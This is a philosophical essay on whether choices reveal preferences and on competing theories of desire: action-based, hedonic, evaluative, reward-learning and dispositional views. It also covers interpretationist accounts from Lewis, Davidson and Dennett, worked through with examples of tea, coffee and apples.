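Berneman (2016) argues in *A Critique of Hausman's Interpretation of Revealed Preference Theory* that choices wouldn't reveal preferences even if we could take beliefs as given, because belief and preference together aren't sufficient for choice. Amartya Sen had given a reason to suspect something like this in his 1977 essay "Rational Fools", where he argued that people sometimes act from commitment. They choose an option they expect to be worse for them than another available option, typically because they think it is the right thing to do.

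Suppose the guest would enjoy coffee more than tea but leaves the last cup for a flatmate. If the thought of his disappointment would have spoiled the coffee for her, leaving it was also the more pleasant option, and Sen would call her motive sympathy. If she would have enjoyed the coffee just as much and left it only because it was his turn, Sen would call her motive commitment.

Hausman and defenders of the choice-based view can both accept that this happens and say that she preferred leaving the coffee. Hausman counts her sense of fairness among the considerations that go into a total evaluation, and Beck points out that this leaves hardly any room for someone to choose against her preferences. But if the utility function includes her commitments, it no longer shows what she would have enjoyed, or what she wanted as opposed to what she felt was her duty. Sen's case is therefore a problem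 mainly for economists who use a single ranking both to predict someone's choices and to measure how well off she is.

Sen's other challenge, from 1993, concerns consistency. A dinner guest who can take either the last apple in the basket or nothing politely takes nothing. If there had been two apples, she would have taken one.

| Apples in the basket | Her options | What she takes |
|---|---|---|
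| One | apple A, or nothing | nothing |
| Two | apple A, apple B, or nothing | apple A |

A person might take apple A when she could also have apple B or nothing, but take nothing when apple B is removed. This violates contraction consistency, the requirement that an option chosen from a menu should still be chosen from any shorter menu that contains it. Unless she is indifferent between apple A and nothing, no ranking of the three options fits both choices. Dietrich and List discuss a version with apples of different sizes, in which a polite guest takes the medium apple, but takes the small one when the large one is gone.

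The guest's choices are rational. The economist has described the options badly, because the guest cares about whether she leaves an apple for someone else. A finer description gives her a consistent ranking: she most prefers to take an apple and leave another, then to take nothing, then to take the last apple. So she takes nothing when the basket holds one apple and takes an apple when it holds two.

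This ranking compares taking the last apple with taking an apple and leaving another behind, but she can never choose between those two options from a single basket. A host could create that choice by inviting her to pick one of two baskets, but then she might treat the invitation itself as a further feature of her options. On a mentalist view, the comparison is easier to understand, since she can judge one situation better than another without having to choose between them.

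Several explanations fit the guest's behaviour. She might follow a rule of politeness, want people to think well of her, or prefer that someone else gets an apple. Dietrich and List insist that there is a fact about which explanation is correct, even if the choices observed so far can't settle it. The explanations attribute different thoughts to her, would lead us to expect different answers if we asked her, and may predict different choices in other situations. For example, a guest who only wants approval has no reason to leave the last apple when nobody is around. The choice-based view can accommodate that test because it uses a choice. It differs from Dietrich and List's view when two explanations predict the same choices in every possible situation and differ only in the thoughts behind them. That difference matters to someone who wants to know the guest's goal, though an economist who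 uses utility as a summary can ignore it.

### Refining the options until nothing is inconsistent

If redescribing the apples can make the polite guest's choices consistent, redescribing options can do the same for anyone's choices. Suppose we include the whole menu in the description of each option, so that "tea, from a menu of tea and coffee" and "tea, from a menu of tea, coffee and water" count as different options. No option then appears on more than one menu, so choices from different menus can't conflict. (If someone chooses differently from the same menu on different days, we can add the date.) We can then write down a utility function that assigns 1 to whatever the person took from each menu and 0 to everything else on it. A function built this way fits any record of choices, even that of the fruit buyer who went round in a circle, but it predicts nothing about the next menu.

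Theorists therefore need some limit on how finely they distinguish outcomes. Buchak (2009) discusses several in *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a review of José Luis Bermúdez's book of that name. John Broome would count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that could make it rational to prefer one to the other. Whether an apple is left for someone else is presumably such a difference, and the date usually isn't. But one then has to know which preferences are rational before using the theory to find out whether someone's are.

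Thoma's condition is more permissive, because a feature only needs to make a difference to what the person chooses. The version of Eve who orders whatever is listed first looked inconsistent when we described her orders as lobster and steak. But she notices which dish is first and would order differently if it changed, so "listed first" belongs in the description, and she then has a consistent preference for first-listed dishes. A waiter could predict her order well from this preference, but consistency is little evidence of what someone cares about. Eve may have no interest in where a dish appears on the menu and just want to stop reading.

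In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people treated options as different when they arguably shouldn't have. Participants were told that a disease threatened 600 people. When offered a choice between saving 200 of them for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, most chose the certain option. When offered a choice between 400 deaths for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, most chose the gamble. Both choices offer the same two options, described first by how many people are saved and then by how many die.

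A psychologist explaining these answers has to count "200 saved" and "400 die" as different options, because people respond to them differently, but anyone criticising the answers has to count them as the same. Buchak concludes that a single theory can't do both whenever people treat options as different but ought to treat them as the same. Frederic Schick, who is concerned with explanation, gives the example of a doctor who values "the patient lives" and "the murderer lives" differently, although both describe the same outcome of the same operation. He proposes adding the agent's understanding of an option to her beliefs and desires. To identify an agent's actual goals, we need to describe options as she understands them, which requires some knowledge of how she thinks.

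### Coarse wants and fine preferences

Many philosophers follow David Lewis in regarding decision theory as a systematic version of common sense about belief and desire. Thoma argues that this can't be right, because decision theory needs fine descriptions of the options, as her flatmate found when he modelled her choice of drinks. His everyday explanations cite coarse wants, such as her wanting some coffee, whatever the date and whoever is in the kitchen. But if ten yes-or-no circumstances can affect her choice, a consistent model must distinguish 1,024 possible mornings and rank 2,048 finely described drinks. It is hard to believe that she has a separate attitude to each of these drinks.

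Thoma says that on a typical morning she is half asleep and thinks only of delicious coffee. She never forms a view about drinking coffee on a day when she has no meeting, isn't late and has enough left for her flatmate, though something would have stopped her if there had been a meeting. She still acts intentionally and for a reason, and may well be doing what best serves her desires overall. She also foresees that she will leave the house five minutes later than if she had made tea. She doesn't intend this delay, but a detailed enough model would have to include it in the outcome.

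Even if people did have such fine preferences, citing them wouldn't explain much. Thoma imagines a child who swaps one mythical-creature card for another and, when asked why, says she preferred the new one. We still don't know whether she wanted it because it was prettier or stronger, or because it completed a set. A full description of everything she noticed about the card wouldn't help, since we couldn't tell which features she chose it for and which she put up with. The useful explanation cites a coarse want. Economists can sometimes infer that want from a pattern of choices, and Thoma points out that they can do so without treating the fine preferences as mental states.

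This is a strong argument against Hausman, because a sleepy coffee drinker doesn't make the total evaluations his account requires. A functionalist has a better answer, which is that each fine-grained preference need not be a separate thought. Suppose Thoma's liking for coffee counts for 2 in favour of coffee every morning, and her wish to stay calm counts for 3 in favour of tea when there is a meeting. These two wants settle what she prefers on mornings with and without a meeting, although she has never considered either kind of morning in full. People have many attitudes like this. For example, most readers have believed for years that a giraffe is taller than a teapot without ever thinking about it.

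Beck defends a version of this answer. He sees no reason to accept Thoma's assumption that functionalists can count a preference as a mental state only if it plays the role of an everyday desire. Functionalists often let a scientific theory define the role instead, and economic theory could do that for preferences. The preference would then be the whole mechanism that leads to coffee on most mornings and tea before a meeting, including the parts that are inactive on a given day.

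Thoma had anticipated something similar. She grants that people may weigh options unconsciously, but asks why this weighing should produce a preference that then produces a choice, when it could just produce the choice. Beck replies that attributing preferences rules out some mechanisms. If someone's choice between coffee and tea depends on whether she has a meeting that morning, and we only saw her on mornings without one, a utility function that always ranks coffee above tea would fit everything we had seen but be wrong about how she decides. That is true, but it doesn't separate Beck from Thoma as clearly as he suggests. The choice-based view also covers what people would choose, so on that view, too, the function is wrong about the mornings we missed.

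The mentalist has a better argument, which is about causes. Suppose a guest chooses coffee over tea, and would also choose a coin toss for coffee over a coin toss for tea, with nothing if she loses. If someone jogs her arm and she picks up the tea by accident, nobody expects her choice between the coin tosses to change. If she loses her taste for coffee, both choices are likely to change. The choices are connected because they have a common cause in her, which a mentalist can identify as her preference for coffee, but someone who only describes the pattern of her choices can't identify it.

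The guest probably does have something that deserves to be called a preference, and it is real in the sense Dietrich and List had in mind. In the meeting example, it consists of a liking for coffee, a wish to stay calm and some way of trading one off against the other. The utility function records the results of that trade-off for each finely described drink. Mentalists who want to explain her choices would do better to put the wants themselves into the model. Dietrich and List have worked on theories of this kind, in which an agent weighs her reasons for choosing. Thoma agrees that such an extension would be useful but denies that the standard theory already contains it.

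### Describing agents and advising them

Okasha (2015), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, argues that the right interpretation of decision theory depends on its purpose. If the aim is to describe how agents behave, he prefers a mentalistic reading, on which utilities and degrees of belief are psychologically real. If the aim is to say how agents ought to choose, he thinks we need a behaviouristic reading, on which these numbers merely represent the agent's preferences. This reading is slightly weaker than the choice-based view, since someone could accept it and still think that preferences are judgments. Thoma would disagree with Okasha about the descriptive aim, because she favours the choice-based view for describing and explaining choices too.

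The guest's drinks illustrate the case for the second half. Her preferences over gambles gave tea a utility of 1, coffee 0.7 and hot water 0. Suppose psychologists could also measure how much she likes each drink, and coffee came out halfway between hot water and tea, at 0.5. The host offers her either coffee or a gamble with a 60% chance of tea and a 40% chance of hot water. The gamble's average liking is 0.6, so an adviser who wants her to maximise average liking will recommend it. But she prefers the coffee, which has a utility of 0.7, compared with an expected utility of 0.6 for the gamble.

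Her preference is compatible with all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, so their theorem gives the adviser no reason to criticise it. He would need a separate argument that people ought to maximise their average liking and disregard any reluctance to gamble. If the numbers only represent her preferences, he needs no such argument. He can advise her to keep her preferences consistent with the four conditions, and if she does, she will maximise expected utility.

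A theory that defines preferences by choices can offer only limited advice. Bermúdez objects, in Buchak's account, that such a theory can't restrict what someone does in a new situation, because whatever she chooses will count as what she prefers. An adviser can point out that her preferences conflict with one another, but if they don't, he has no basis for telling her that she ought to want something else.

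## Goals as desires

A mentalist who builds her model out of desires, such as a liking for coffee or a wish to stay calm, needs some idea of what a desire is. Someone who wants tea tends to put the kettle on. She also tends to enjoy the thought of tea, keep coming back to it, mind not having any, and think a cup would be a good idea. Philosophers disagree about which of these tendencies make her state a desire and which usually just accompany it. A record of her choices gives an economist direct evidence only of what she does, so how much he can learn about her desires depends partly on which philosophers are right.

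### Being moved to act

The most widely held view identifies a desire with the tendency to act. Lauria and Deonna (2017), in *Reconsidering Some Dogmas about Desires*, call this the main dogma about desire. Michael Smith (1987) gave it an influential defence in *The Humean Theory of Motivation*. On his account, to want something is to be disposed to do whatever one believes is likely to bring it about. A person can therefore want a mango without going to the shop for one, if she is asleep or wants something else more. Mere tics don't count as desires on this account, because they don't depend on such beliefs. A woman with a stutter is disposed to stutter, but she isn't disposed to do whatever she believes would make her stutter.

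Smith argues that anyone who acts for a reason has a goal, and that a goal, unlike a belief, tends to persist when the person sees that the world doesn't match it. Someone who believes that her cup is full stops believing it when she sees that it is empty. Someone who wants it to be full goes on wanting that, and is disposed to fill it. Philosophers call this a difference in direction of fit. Smith takes desires to be states with the same direction of fit as goals, which explains why beliefs alone don't give people goals.

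Dennis Stampe's counterexample is a nervous tennis player who believes that serving a certain way will make him double-fault, and whose nerves then make him serve that way. He is disposed to do what he believes will produce a double fault, but he doesn't want one. Ruth Millikan and David Papineau avoid the problem by appealing to the functions of mental states. A desire has the function of moving people to act, whereas an anxious belief doesn't have the function of bringing about the feared outcome.

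Smith's definition may also leave out some desires. People can want never to have been born, or want a committee to decide in their favour regardless of what they do. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on desire mentions the reply that these are wishes, not desires. That seems fair for the first case, but an applicant waiting for a verdict she can no longer influence surely wants it to go her way.

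Another complaint is that action is too crude a guide to desire. A parent who reluctantly goes to a school meeting because she thinks she ought to has much the same disposition to get there as one who is looking forward to it. Smith can say that both want to go. Philosophers who find that answer unsatisfying often suggest that only the second parent wants to go, because only she takes pleasure in the prospect.

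### Pleasure in the prospect

Galen Strawson supports a pleasure-based theory of desire by arguing that we can conceive of creatures that feel but cannot act. If such a creature were pleased whenever the sun came out and miserable whenever it rained, we would naturally say that it wanted sunshine.

On the simplest hedonic theory of desire, to want something is to be disposed to feel pleased when you believe you have it, or displeased when you believe you don't. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, tests this with examples of people who want to watch bossaball, an unusual sport. Barbara is depressed without knowing it. She asks the bartender to leave the game on and feels nothing when he does. Smithies thinks she still has the disposition and her depression only blocks it. Charlotte is a harder case, because what appeals to her is not knowing whether she will ever see the game again.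 She will lose interest as soon as she finds out either way. So although she now wants to see it, she isn't disposed to feel pleased or displeased once she knows.

Smithies therefore holds that to want something is to be disposed to feel pleasure when you imagine having it, or displeasure when you imagine not having it. Charlotte meets this condition, and so does Helena in *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, who enjoys imagining that Demetrius loves her and is wretched because he doesn't.

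Critics of pleasure-based theories object that pleasure is usually what people get from satisfying a desire, so it can't be the desire itself. This tells against Carolyn Morillo, who identified desires with episodes of pleasure, more than against Smithies, since a disposition to feel pleasure isn't itself a pleasure. His account of strength looks more vulnerable. He holds that a desire is as strong as the pleasure the person would take in imagining its object. A contented accountant might love to imagine running away to sea and yet turn down every chance to go. One can say that she has a desire to go and that other desires outweigh it, but on this measure it could be the strongest she has. (Psychologists have also found ways to separate wanting from liking in experiments.)

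### Seeming good

According to an idea that may go back to Socrates, to want something is simply to think it good. In a strict version of this idea, a rational person is motivated towards something exactly as much as she believes it to be good. David Lewis showed that this version leads to contradictions within a familiar form of decision theory, because rational people revise their beliefs and their desires in different ways.

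Stampe and Graham Oddie avoid Lewis's result by comparing desire to perception. On their view, to want a cake is for it to appear good. It can appear good even to someone who has concluded that it isn't, just as a stick in water can look bent to someone who knows that it's straight. In support, Stampe points out that "I believe it would be good, but it doesn't appeal to me" makes sense, while "I want it, but nothing about it seems good to me" sounds like a contradiction.

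Animals are a hard case because rats want to get away from cats, but they presumably have no concept of goodness, and it is doubtful that they perceive anything as good. One could credit the rat with a very primitive appearance of goodness, but it is hard to say what that consists of beyond the rat's being drawn to some things and repelled by others, which the action-based theory already described. People present a difficulty too. According to Philosophy News, Hazlett holds that a desire is accurate only if its object is good. If nothing were good, every desire would then be a mistake, yet it seems that it would still be all right to want some things.

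### Learning from reward

Timothy Schroeder's *Three Faces of Desire* (2004) relies more on the method of chemistry than on reflection on examples. People recognised water by its look and taste before they knew it was H2O. Schroeder thinks that action, pleasure and some kinds of attention are similarly signs by which we recognise desire, and that desire itself is their common cause. He finds this cause in the brain's reward system, which releases dopamine and drives an unconscious kind of learning. On his theory, to desire something is to use representations of it to drive this learning. Roughly, if tea works as a reward for the guest, her brain strengthens whatever tendencies led to her getting it.

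Morillo concluded that activity in the same reward system is pleasure. Schroeder replies that it only causes pleasure, and some evidence supports him. Rats without a working reward system can still enjoy tastes, and some drugs produce pleasure without acting through that system. But a reviewer of his book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews warned that its major claims about the science are often questionable. Schroeder kept the theory in *In Praise of Desire*, a later book with Nomy Arpaly. According to a review of that book in the same journal, the theory holds that neither motivation nor feeling is essential to desire.

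One advantage of the theory is that it explains how desires can stay the same while their effects vary. A father is quicker to help his daughter when he is wide awake than when he is exhausted, and the idea of a dog biting her upsets him more than the idea of her catching chickenpox, even if he thinks the two would harm her about equally. He wants her to be well just as much when he is tired. If his desire were just a tendency to act, or to feel, it would seem to rise and fall with his mood.

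However, Schroeder has to accept that a creature could want sunny days without being able to move or feel anything, so long as it could represent and learn in the right way. Unlike Strawson's creature, it would not even enjoy the sunshine, and many people will find it impossible to believe that it wants anything. Schroeder has to answer that such intuitions are no better a guide to desire than they were to the composition of water. If he is right, the fourth working test, fit with the agent's inner workings, becomes far stricter than a functionalist would make it, because an agent with no reward-based learning would have no desires.

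### The whole pattern

Each of these theories identifies the desire with one of the tea drinker's tendencies, or with their cause, and treats the rest as side effects. A functionalist can instead say that a desire is an internal state that plays enough of the usual roles. Schwitzgebel (2012), in *A Dispositional Approach to Attitudes*, also avoids singling out one tendency, but he doesn't define desire as an internal state. He holds that to have a desire is to match, closely enough, the pattern of dispositions that people would regard as typical of someone who has it. He compares this to being an extravert, which people don't think requires some further fact underlying a love of parties and ease with strangers.

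Schwitzgebel (2024), in *A Dispositionalist Approach to Desire and Valuing*, sorts the dispositions into three kinds, using the example of his wish for his daughter to do well at school. He is disposed to encourage her and to buy what she needs. He would feel glad if she succeeded and anxious if she stopped working. He is also disposed to make certain plans and to reject desires that conflict with this one. These dispositions hold only when other things are equal, since he wouldn't encourage her to do her homework if the house were on fire.

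In his best argument, Schwitzgebel imagines visitors from the star Beta Hydri who trade two ounces of gold for one of molybdenum, daydream about going home with a hoard of it, and feel a pleasant swelling in their shoulders when a trade succeeds. Nobody on Earth knows how their minds work, but it is still natural to say that they value molybdenum over gold. Schwitzgebel thinks this would remain true whatever we discovered about their insides. Presumably it would also be true of an AI system that matched the whole pattern, including the feelings.

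His view also leaves room for cases with no clear answer. Suppose a dieter feels an urge to eat some chocolate cake, sincerely tells himself that he wants to leave it, and looks away to avoid giving in. Schwitzgebel suggests that the dieter may only partly match the pattern for wanting the cake, though we could also credit him with two opposed desires. The patterns for different attitudes also overlap. Schwitzgebel once had a neighbour, whom he calls Ethan, who owned an expensive new truck and said he couldn't afford a four-year college. If Ethan's whole way of living fitted that choice, it makes little difference whether we say that he wanted the truck more than the education, valued it more, or thought it more important.

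Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum object that stored mental representations explain some psychological phenomena that dispositions don't. The objection matters for the first working test, that the goal helps to cause the choice. If wanting tea is a pattern that includes choosing tea, then "she took it because she wanted it" places her choice in that pattern, much as Thoma's thin explanations do. What produces the pattern is a separate matter, which Schwitzgebel says he isn't trying to describe. But his pattern is much richer than an economist's. Two people who would make all the same choices could still differ in what they desire if they felt and thought differently about what they chose.

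### What a ranking leaves out

On any of these theories, a desire has an object, which determines what would satisfy it. If the guest wants tea, there is usually a fact about whether she wants to drink a cup soon, to drink one some day, or just to have one in front of her. The object can be hard to state in full, since she might complain that stale tea wasn't what she wanted. But it is much less specific than the options in a ranking, and, as with the child's card, we can't tell from the ranking which part of an option's description she wanted.

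Desires also differ in strength. Philosophers who favour the action-based theory usually say that one desire is stronger than another if, other things being equal, the person would act on it when she believed she could satisfy either but not both. Smithies measures strength by pleasure, and Schroeder could measure it by how much learning a reward produces. The numbers that von Neumann and Morgenstern derived from gambles instead measure how far apart whole options stand for a person, all things considered.

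People want some things for their own sake and others only as a means. A father can want his daughter to be well both for her own sake and because he sleeps badly when she isn't. If the guest wants tea only as a means to staying calm, she should stop wanting it once she learns that this tea is stronger than the coffee. Wanting something as a means is also different from wanting it as an instance of something else. A man who keeps himself from shouting at a noisy drunk because he wants to be civil is being civil by keeping quiet, not using silence to achieve civility later. A ranking puts silence above shouting whether he wants silence as a means to civility or as an instance of it.

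A desire can outlast the decision that goes against it. Someone who gets up to make breakfast may still long for bed. Ashwell (2009), in *Desires and Dispositions*, complains that philosophers had not recognised that people can have conflicting dispositions to behave. A ranking places the second option below the first, but doesn't show whether the person badly wanted what she gave up or never cared about it.

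### Coffee or punctuality

Suppose a commuter has a desire for coffee with strength 3 and a desire to be on time with strength 5. She can stop at a café and be late, or go straight to work and arrive on time without coffee. For simplicity, assume she values an option by adding up the strengths of the desires it satisfies. The café stop is then worth 3 and going straight to work is worth 5, so she prefers to go straight to work, and does.

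Quite different desires would have led to the same choice:

| What she wants | Value of the café stop | Value of going straight to work |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee (3) and punctuality (5) | 3 | 5 |
| Coffee (1) and punctuality (2) | 1 | 2 |
| Only to arrive early (4) | 0 | 4 |

The woman in the last row doesn't care about coffee at all, so she gives up nothing by walking past the café. An observer who sees only that she goes straight to work can't tell her from the others.

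More choices would help. Suppose the queue is sometimes short, so that stopping makes her late only with probability q, though she never arrives early if she stops. With strengths 3 and 5, stopping has an expected value of 3 + 5(1 − q), which is more than 5, the value of not stopping, whenever q is below 0.6. With strengths 1 and 2, she stops only if q is below 0.5. At a 55% risk of being late, the first woman buys coffee and the second doesn't. The woman who only wants to be early never stops, whatever the risk.

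No value of q would distinguish strengths of 3 and 5 from strengths of 6 and 10. Whether the two women differ depends on what desires are. If Smithies is right, the woman with the larger numbers takes more pleasure in imagining both the coffee and the punctual arrival. If strength is only a matter of which desire a person acts on, one woman wants the coffee and the punctual arrival as strongly as the other does.

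### Single desires or comparisons

The example built a preference out of two desires. In "Preferences vs. Desires" (2015), Armin Schulz asked whether minds work in that order. Perhaps the basic state is a comparison, such as caring more about punctuality than about coffee, and describing how much she wants coffee on its own summarizes many comparisons. He argued that two tempting ways of settling the question both fail.

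Rational choice theory starts with comparisons and derives numbers from them, but this is only the order in which theorists prove things. The theory fits a mind that stores two desires with strengths 3 and 5 and generates an orderly set of preferences over gambles from them. It also fits a mind that starts with those preferences and behaves as if it had stored the strengths.

The other is to ask which arrangement would be more efficient for a brain to run. This seems to favour desires. John Pollock calculated that about three hundred facts about desires could replace at least a billion billion comparisons between pairs of options. But a mind based on comparisons wouldn't have to store them all, so his calculation isn't decisive. If ten options are ranked in order, for example, nine comparisons between neighbours are enough to work out all 45. Such a mind could also compare single features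 and use those to compare whole options when it needed to. A mind based on desires needs less storage, but it has to add up the strengths of its desires at every choice. We would need to know how demanding storage and calculation are for a brain, and brains may not have ended up with the most efficient design anyway.

Introspection doesn't settle whether comparisons are basic either. Von Neumann and Morgenstern based their measurements on what they called an "immediate sensation of preference", and people can tell that they care more about a father's health than about the laundry without being able to say how much more. But people can't introspect most of what goes on in their minds, so this doesn't show that comparisons are basic. Schulz himself leans towards comparisons because he thinks they make some observed patterns in people's decisions easier to explain. Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul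 Slovic found that people may choose one bet over another and yet bid more for the one they passed up, which suggests that in some cases there may be no settled fact about how much a person wants something overall.

### Wedgwood's argument against utility

In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Ralph Wedgwood argues that people's actual preferences don't fit a utility function, even if those people are perfectly rational. He rejects the neo-Humean view that rational choices maximise expected utility, where utility measures a person's own preferences and not how good her options are. He thinks that rationality is a property of real mental states, so he asks which real mental state a preference could be, and considers likings, choices and judgments of value.

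Someone can have conflicting likings without being irrational. A man can like an acquaintance's company because she is witty and dislike it because she is callous. If he likes an evening with her more than an evening alone in one way and less in another, his likings don't give a ranking of the two evenings.

To test the idea that preferences are choices, Wedgwood adapts a case of John Broome's. Someone can choose a career in the army or one in the church, and neither seems better, so she counts both as acceptable. If she is also offered an army career that pays $500 more, she counts that career and the church as acceptable but rules out the original army career. So she puts the church ahead of the original army career when she has three options, but not when she has two. No utility function can represent both sets of choices, because it must give each option the same utility whatever the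 other options are.

If preferences are judgments that one option is better, they are beliefs, and people hold beliefs with more or less confidence. Suppose someone is 51% sure that A is better than B by 1 unit, and thinks there is a 49% chance that B is better by 100. She believes that A is probably better but would be foolish to choose it. To make her choices sensible, we have to say that she prefers whichever option has the higher expected goodness. Such preferences meet the coherence conditions, but Wedgwood points out that utility is then redundant, because her estimates of goodness already determine what she prefers.

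He also objects to the conditions themselves. The usual representation theorems require a complete ranking of infinitely many options, and a finite mind can't form infinitely many preferences.

A defender of utility can answer much of this. In the careers case, the natural description is that the person rules out the original army career because the better-paid one beats it, and that she still has no preference between it and the church. Suppose she has two ways of weighing the careers, neither of which she is prepared to give up:

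| | Army | Better-paid army | Church |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favouring the army | 10 | 11 | 5 |
| Favouring the church | 5 | 6 | 10 |

If she counts an option as acceptable when it ranks first on at least one row, she will accept either career on the small menu and rule out the original army career on the large one. Those are the choices Wedgwood describes, and no option's utility has changed. He sets out this rule earlier in the paper. It fails here only if accepting one option while rejecting another must count as preferring the first, and a mentalist has no reason to grant that.

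The commuter's desires for coffee and punctuality conflict, but her preference can be the result of weighing them and need not be either one. Wedgwood replies that an all-things-considered desire would have to come from reasoning, which would make it a kind of choice or judgment. That doesn't seem to follow, since Thoma's half-asleep coffee drinker hardly reasons, and her wants can be weighed against each other without her thinking about it. Wedgwood also doubts that a mere disposition to prefer something has to meet the same rational demands as an actual preference. But a standing desire is more than a disposition to have desires later. A tea lover's interest in new teas explains why she notices an unfamiliar tin in someone else's kitchen before she has any wish to try it.

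Strengths of 3 and 5 determine what the commuter would do at all of the infinitely many values of q, so she doesn't need to have compared them all. Wedgwood concedes that people who take strengths to be real psychological facts don't need a complete ranking, because they don't rely on a representation theorem to show that strengths exist. He argues against them that a rational person's likings and choices needn't meet even the coherence conditions, which utility requires on any reading.

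His complaint about redundancy is harder to answer. The commuter's two desires explain her choice, and a utility of 5 for going straight to work only represents what they add up to. But this doesn't support his own view that rational people are guided by expected goodness, since she might want her coffee without having any opinion about how good it would be to have it.

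## Attitudes as the best interpretation of behaviour

As the case of Romeo showed, we need to know an agent's beliefs to infer her desires from her behaviour, and her desires to infer her beliefs. Interpretationists accept this and infer both at once. On their view, an agent has the beliefs and desires that the best overall interpretation of her behaviour assigns to her.

### Solving for Karl

Lewis (1974), in *Radical Interpretation*, imagines a man called Karl about whom we know every physical fact and nothing else. We know how he moves, what light and sound reach him, what has happened to him, and how he would have moved in other circumstances. From this we have to work out what he believes, what he desires and what his words mean. Nobody could do this in practice, but Lewis uses the all-knowing interpreter to dramatise the question of how the physical facts about Karl determine the facts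 about his mind.

Behaviour here means bare bodily movement. The path of Karl's fingers counts as behaviour, but his signing a cheque doesn't, because signing involves an intention. To infer Karl's beliefs and desires from his movements, the interpreter uses principles that Lewis takes from common sense. The Rationalization Principle requires Karl's beliefs and desires to give him good reasons for what he does. In terms of decision theory, given those beliefs and desires, whatever he does should have at least as high an expected utility as anything else he could have done. The Principle of Charity requires him to believe and desire what he ought to. We can judge this only by our own standards, so he should believe and desire roughly what we would have in his place. He needn't agree with us, since he may have had misleading evidence or learned to like raw eel.

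Suppose Karl walks past a café. His behaviour makes sense if he wants to be on time, but also if he wants coffee and thinks the café is closed or poisons its customers. Charity counts against attributing the first belief to him if light from an "open" sign has just reached his eyes, and against attributing the second if nothing in his life would have made anyone suspect poisoning. The interpreter can also consider what Karl would do on a day when he was early.

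Lewis adds four more principles, which mostly connect Karl's attitudes with his language. Lewis is inclined to settle the attitudes first, treating speech as more behaviour to make sense of, and then work out what Karl's words mean. Davidson, in *A Unified Theory of Thought, Meaning, and Action*, denies that we can reduce belief, desire and meaning to anything more behavioural or neurological, or analyse any of them in terms of the others. His interpreter has to work out all three together.

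### What the Bolker-Jeffrey theorem contributes

Hattiangadi and Stefánsson say in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory* that the best argument that an interpreter could succeed relies on a representation theorem. Ethan Bolker proved the theorem in 1966 for a decision theory that Richard Jeffrey published in 1965.

In Jeffrey's theory, an agent ranks propositions by how much she would welcome the news that they are true. The desirability of a proposition is the average desirability of the ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. For two propositions A and B that can't both be true,

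desirability of (A or B) = [p(A) × desirability of A + p(B) × desirability of B] ÷ [p(A) + p(B)].

With this formula, we can infer beliefs from a ranking. Suppose that Karla (Hattiangadi and Stefánsson's counterpart to Karl) would be equally pleased if only her brother visited on Sunday or if only her sister did, and less pleased if nobody came. We ask whether she would rather hear that either her brother will come alone or nobody will, or that either her sister will come alone or nobody will. If she prefers the news about her brother, she must think he is more likely to come alone than her sister is, because a more likely good outcome raises the average more. For example, suppose a visit from either sibling alone has a desirability of 10 and no visit has a desirability of 0, and Karla assigns a probability of 0.3 to only her brother coming, 0.2 to only her sister coming and 0.2 to nobody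 coming. The news about her brother then has a desirability of 3 ÷ 0.5 = 6, and the news about her sister 2 ÷ 0.4 = 5.

The theorem turns this trick into a general result, for rankings that meet these conditions:

- The ranking is complete, transitive and continuous.
- If two propositions can't both be true and one ranks higher, "one or the other" ranks between them.
- If the visitor test shows that two equally welcome propositions are equally likely, it shows the same whichever suitable third possibility replaces "nobody comes".
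- The agent ranks an endlessly divisible stock of propositions, so that she can always split one into more specific ones.

Bolker proved that some probability function and some desirability function then reproduce the ranking through Jeffrey's formula. The theorem shows only that we can represent Karla as having certain degrees of belief and desire. An interpretationist who relies on it must also claim that having those attitudes just is being representable in this way. He also has to explain how the interpreter learns her preferences from physical facts, since a preference for tea over coffee is already a state of mind.

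Davidson's answer was to let Karla choose between sentences of her own language before the interpreter knows what they mean. The interpreter would use the pattern of her choices to identify the connective that means "not both", which is enough to define "and", "or" and "not". He could then use the theorem to find out how strongly she believes each sentence, and look for meanings that make most of her beliefs true. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson are puzzled about how the interpreter could tell whether she picks a sentence because she believes it or because she wants it to be true. They also cite Wlodek Rabinowicz's point that the theorem needs more propositions than any language has sentences.

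### Inner causes or useful predictions

Interpretationists disagree about what the interpreter has found. For Daniel Dennett, an agent has a goal if treating it as having one predicts its behaviour well enough. Someone playing against a chess computer could try to predict its moves from its circuits, but does much better by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are. Dennett calls this taking the intentional stance. He thinks the resulting goals are more than fictions because they capture real patterns in behaviour. Martian physicists who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers as he phones in an order would still miss such a pattern if they didn't see that he could have placed the same order with quite different movements.

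Shea, in *Realist Representational Explanations of Agency Should Require Some Unity of Purpose*, a piece about AI systems, points out that accounts of this kind build in some coherence. If someone at a buffet wants both food and her friends' good opinion, but keeps sacrificing first one and then the other, treating her as pursuing these goals won't predict much. A theory that identifies goals with inner representations has to add coherence as a separate requirement, because a system could contain many representations of goals and still keep undermining itself.

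Lewis, by contrast, thought that beliefs and desires were inner states that cause behaviour. Elliott, in *Radical Misinterpretation*, argues that many critics have missed this, partly because of how Lewis wrote his 1974 paper. On Elliott's reading, the principles of interpretation describe the causal role that common sense gives to beliefs and desires. Karl has whichever attitudes correspond to his inner states, and this depends on the role those states typically play in people like Karl, not only in Karl himself. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Radical Interpretation"*, regretted having stated the problem in "an unduly individualistic way". He can allow, as Dennett seemingly cannot, that Karl might think himself a fool and long for fame even if these attitudes aren't the best explanation of his own behaviour, because Karl is in states that play the roles of these attitudes in other people.

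Lewis compared assigning beliefs and desires to measuring temperature. We use numbers to keep track of the real motion of molecules, but the molecules don't contain numbers. In the same way, a utility function can describe a real state of Karl's brain without his brain storing any utilities. But that state is his whole system of beliefs and desires, and Lewis left open whether it divides into separate parts. This matters for the first working test, which is whether the goal helps to cause the choice. If the guest took tea in order to stay calm, Lewis's theory implies that her whole system of attitudes moved her, but not that her wish for calm was a separate cause within it.

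An economist who takes the choice-based view must already know an agent's beliefs to describe her options. An interpretationist has to infer them from how she responds to evidence as well as how she chooses. In Elliott's example, Karl's fear of clowns consists partly in the fact that he would run away if he saw a red nose and silly shoes, even if he never encounters a clown.

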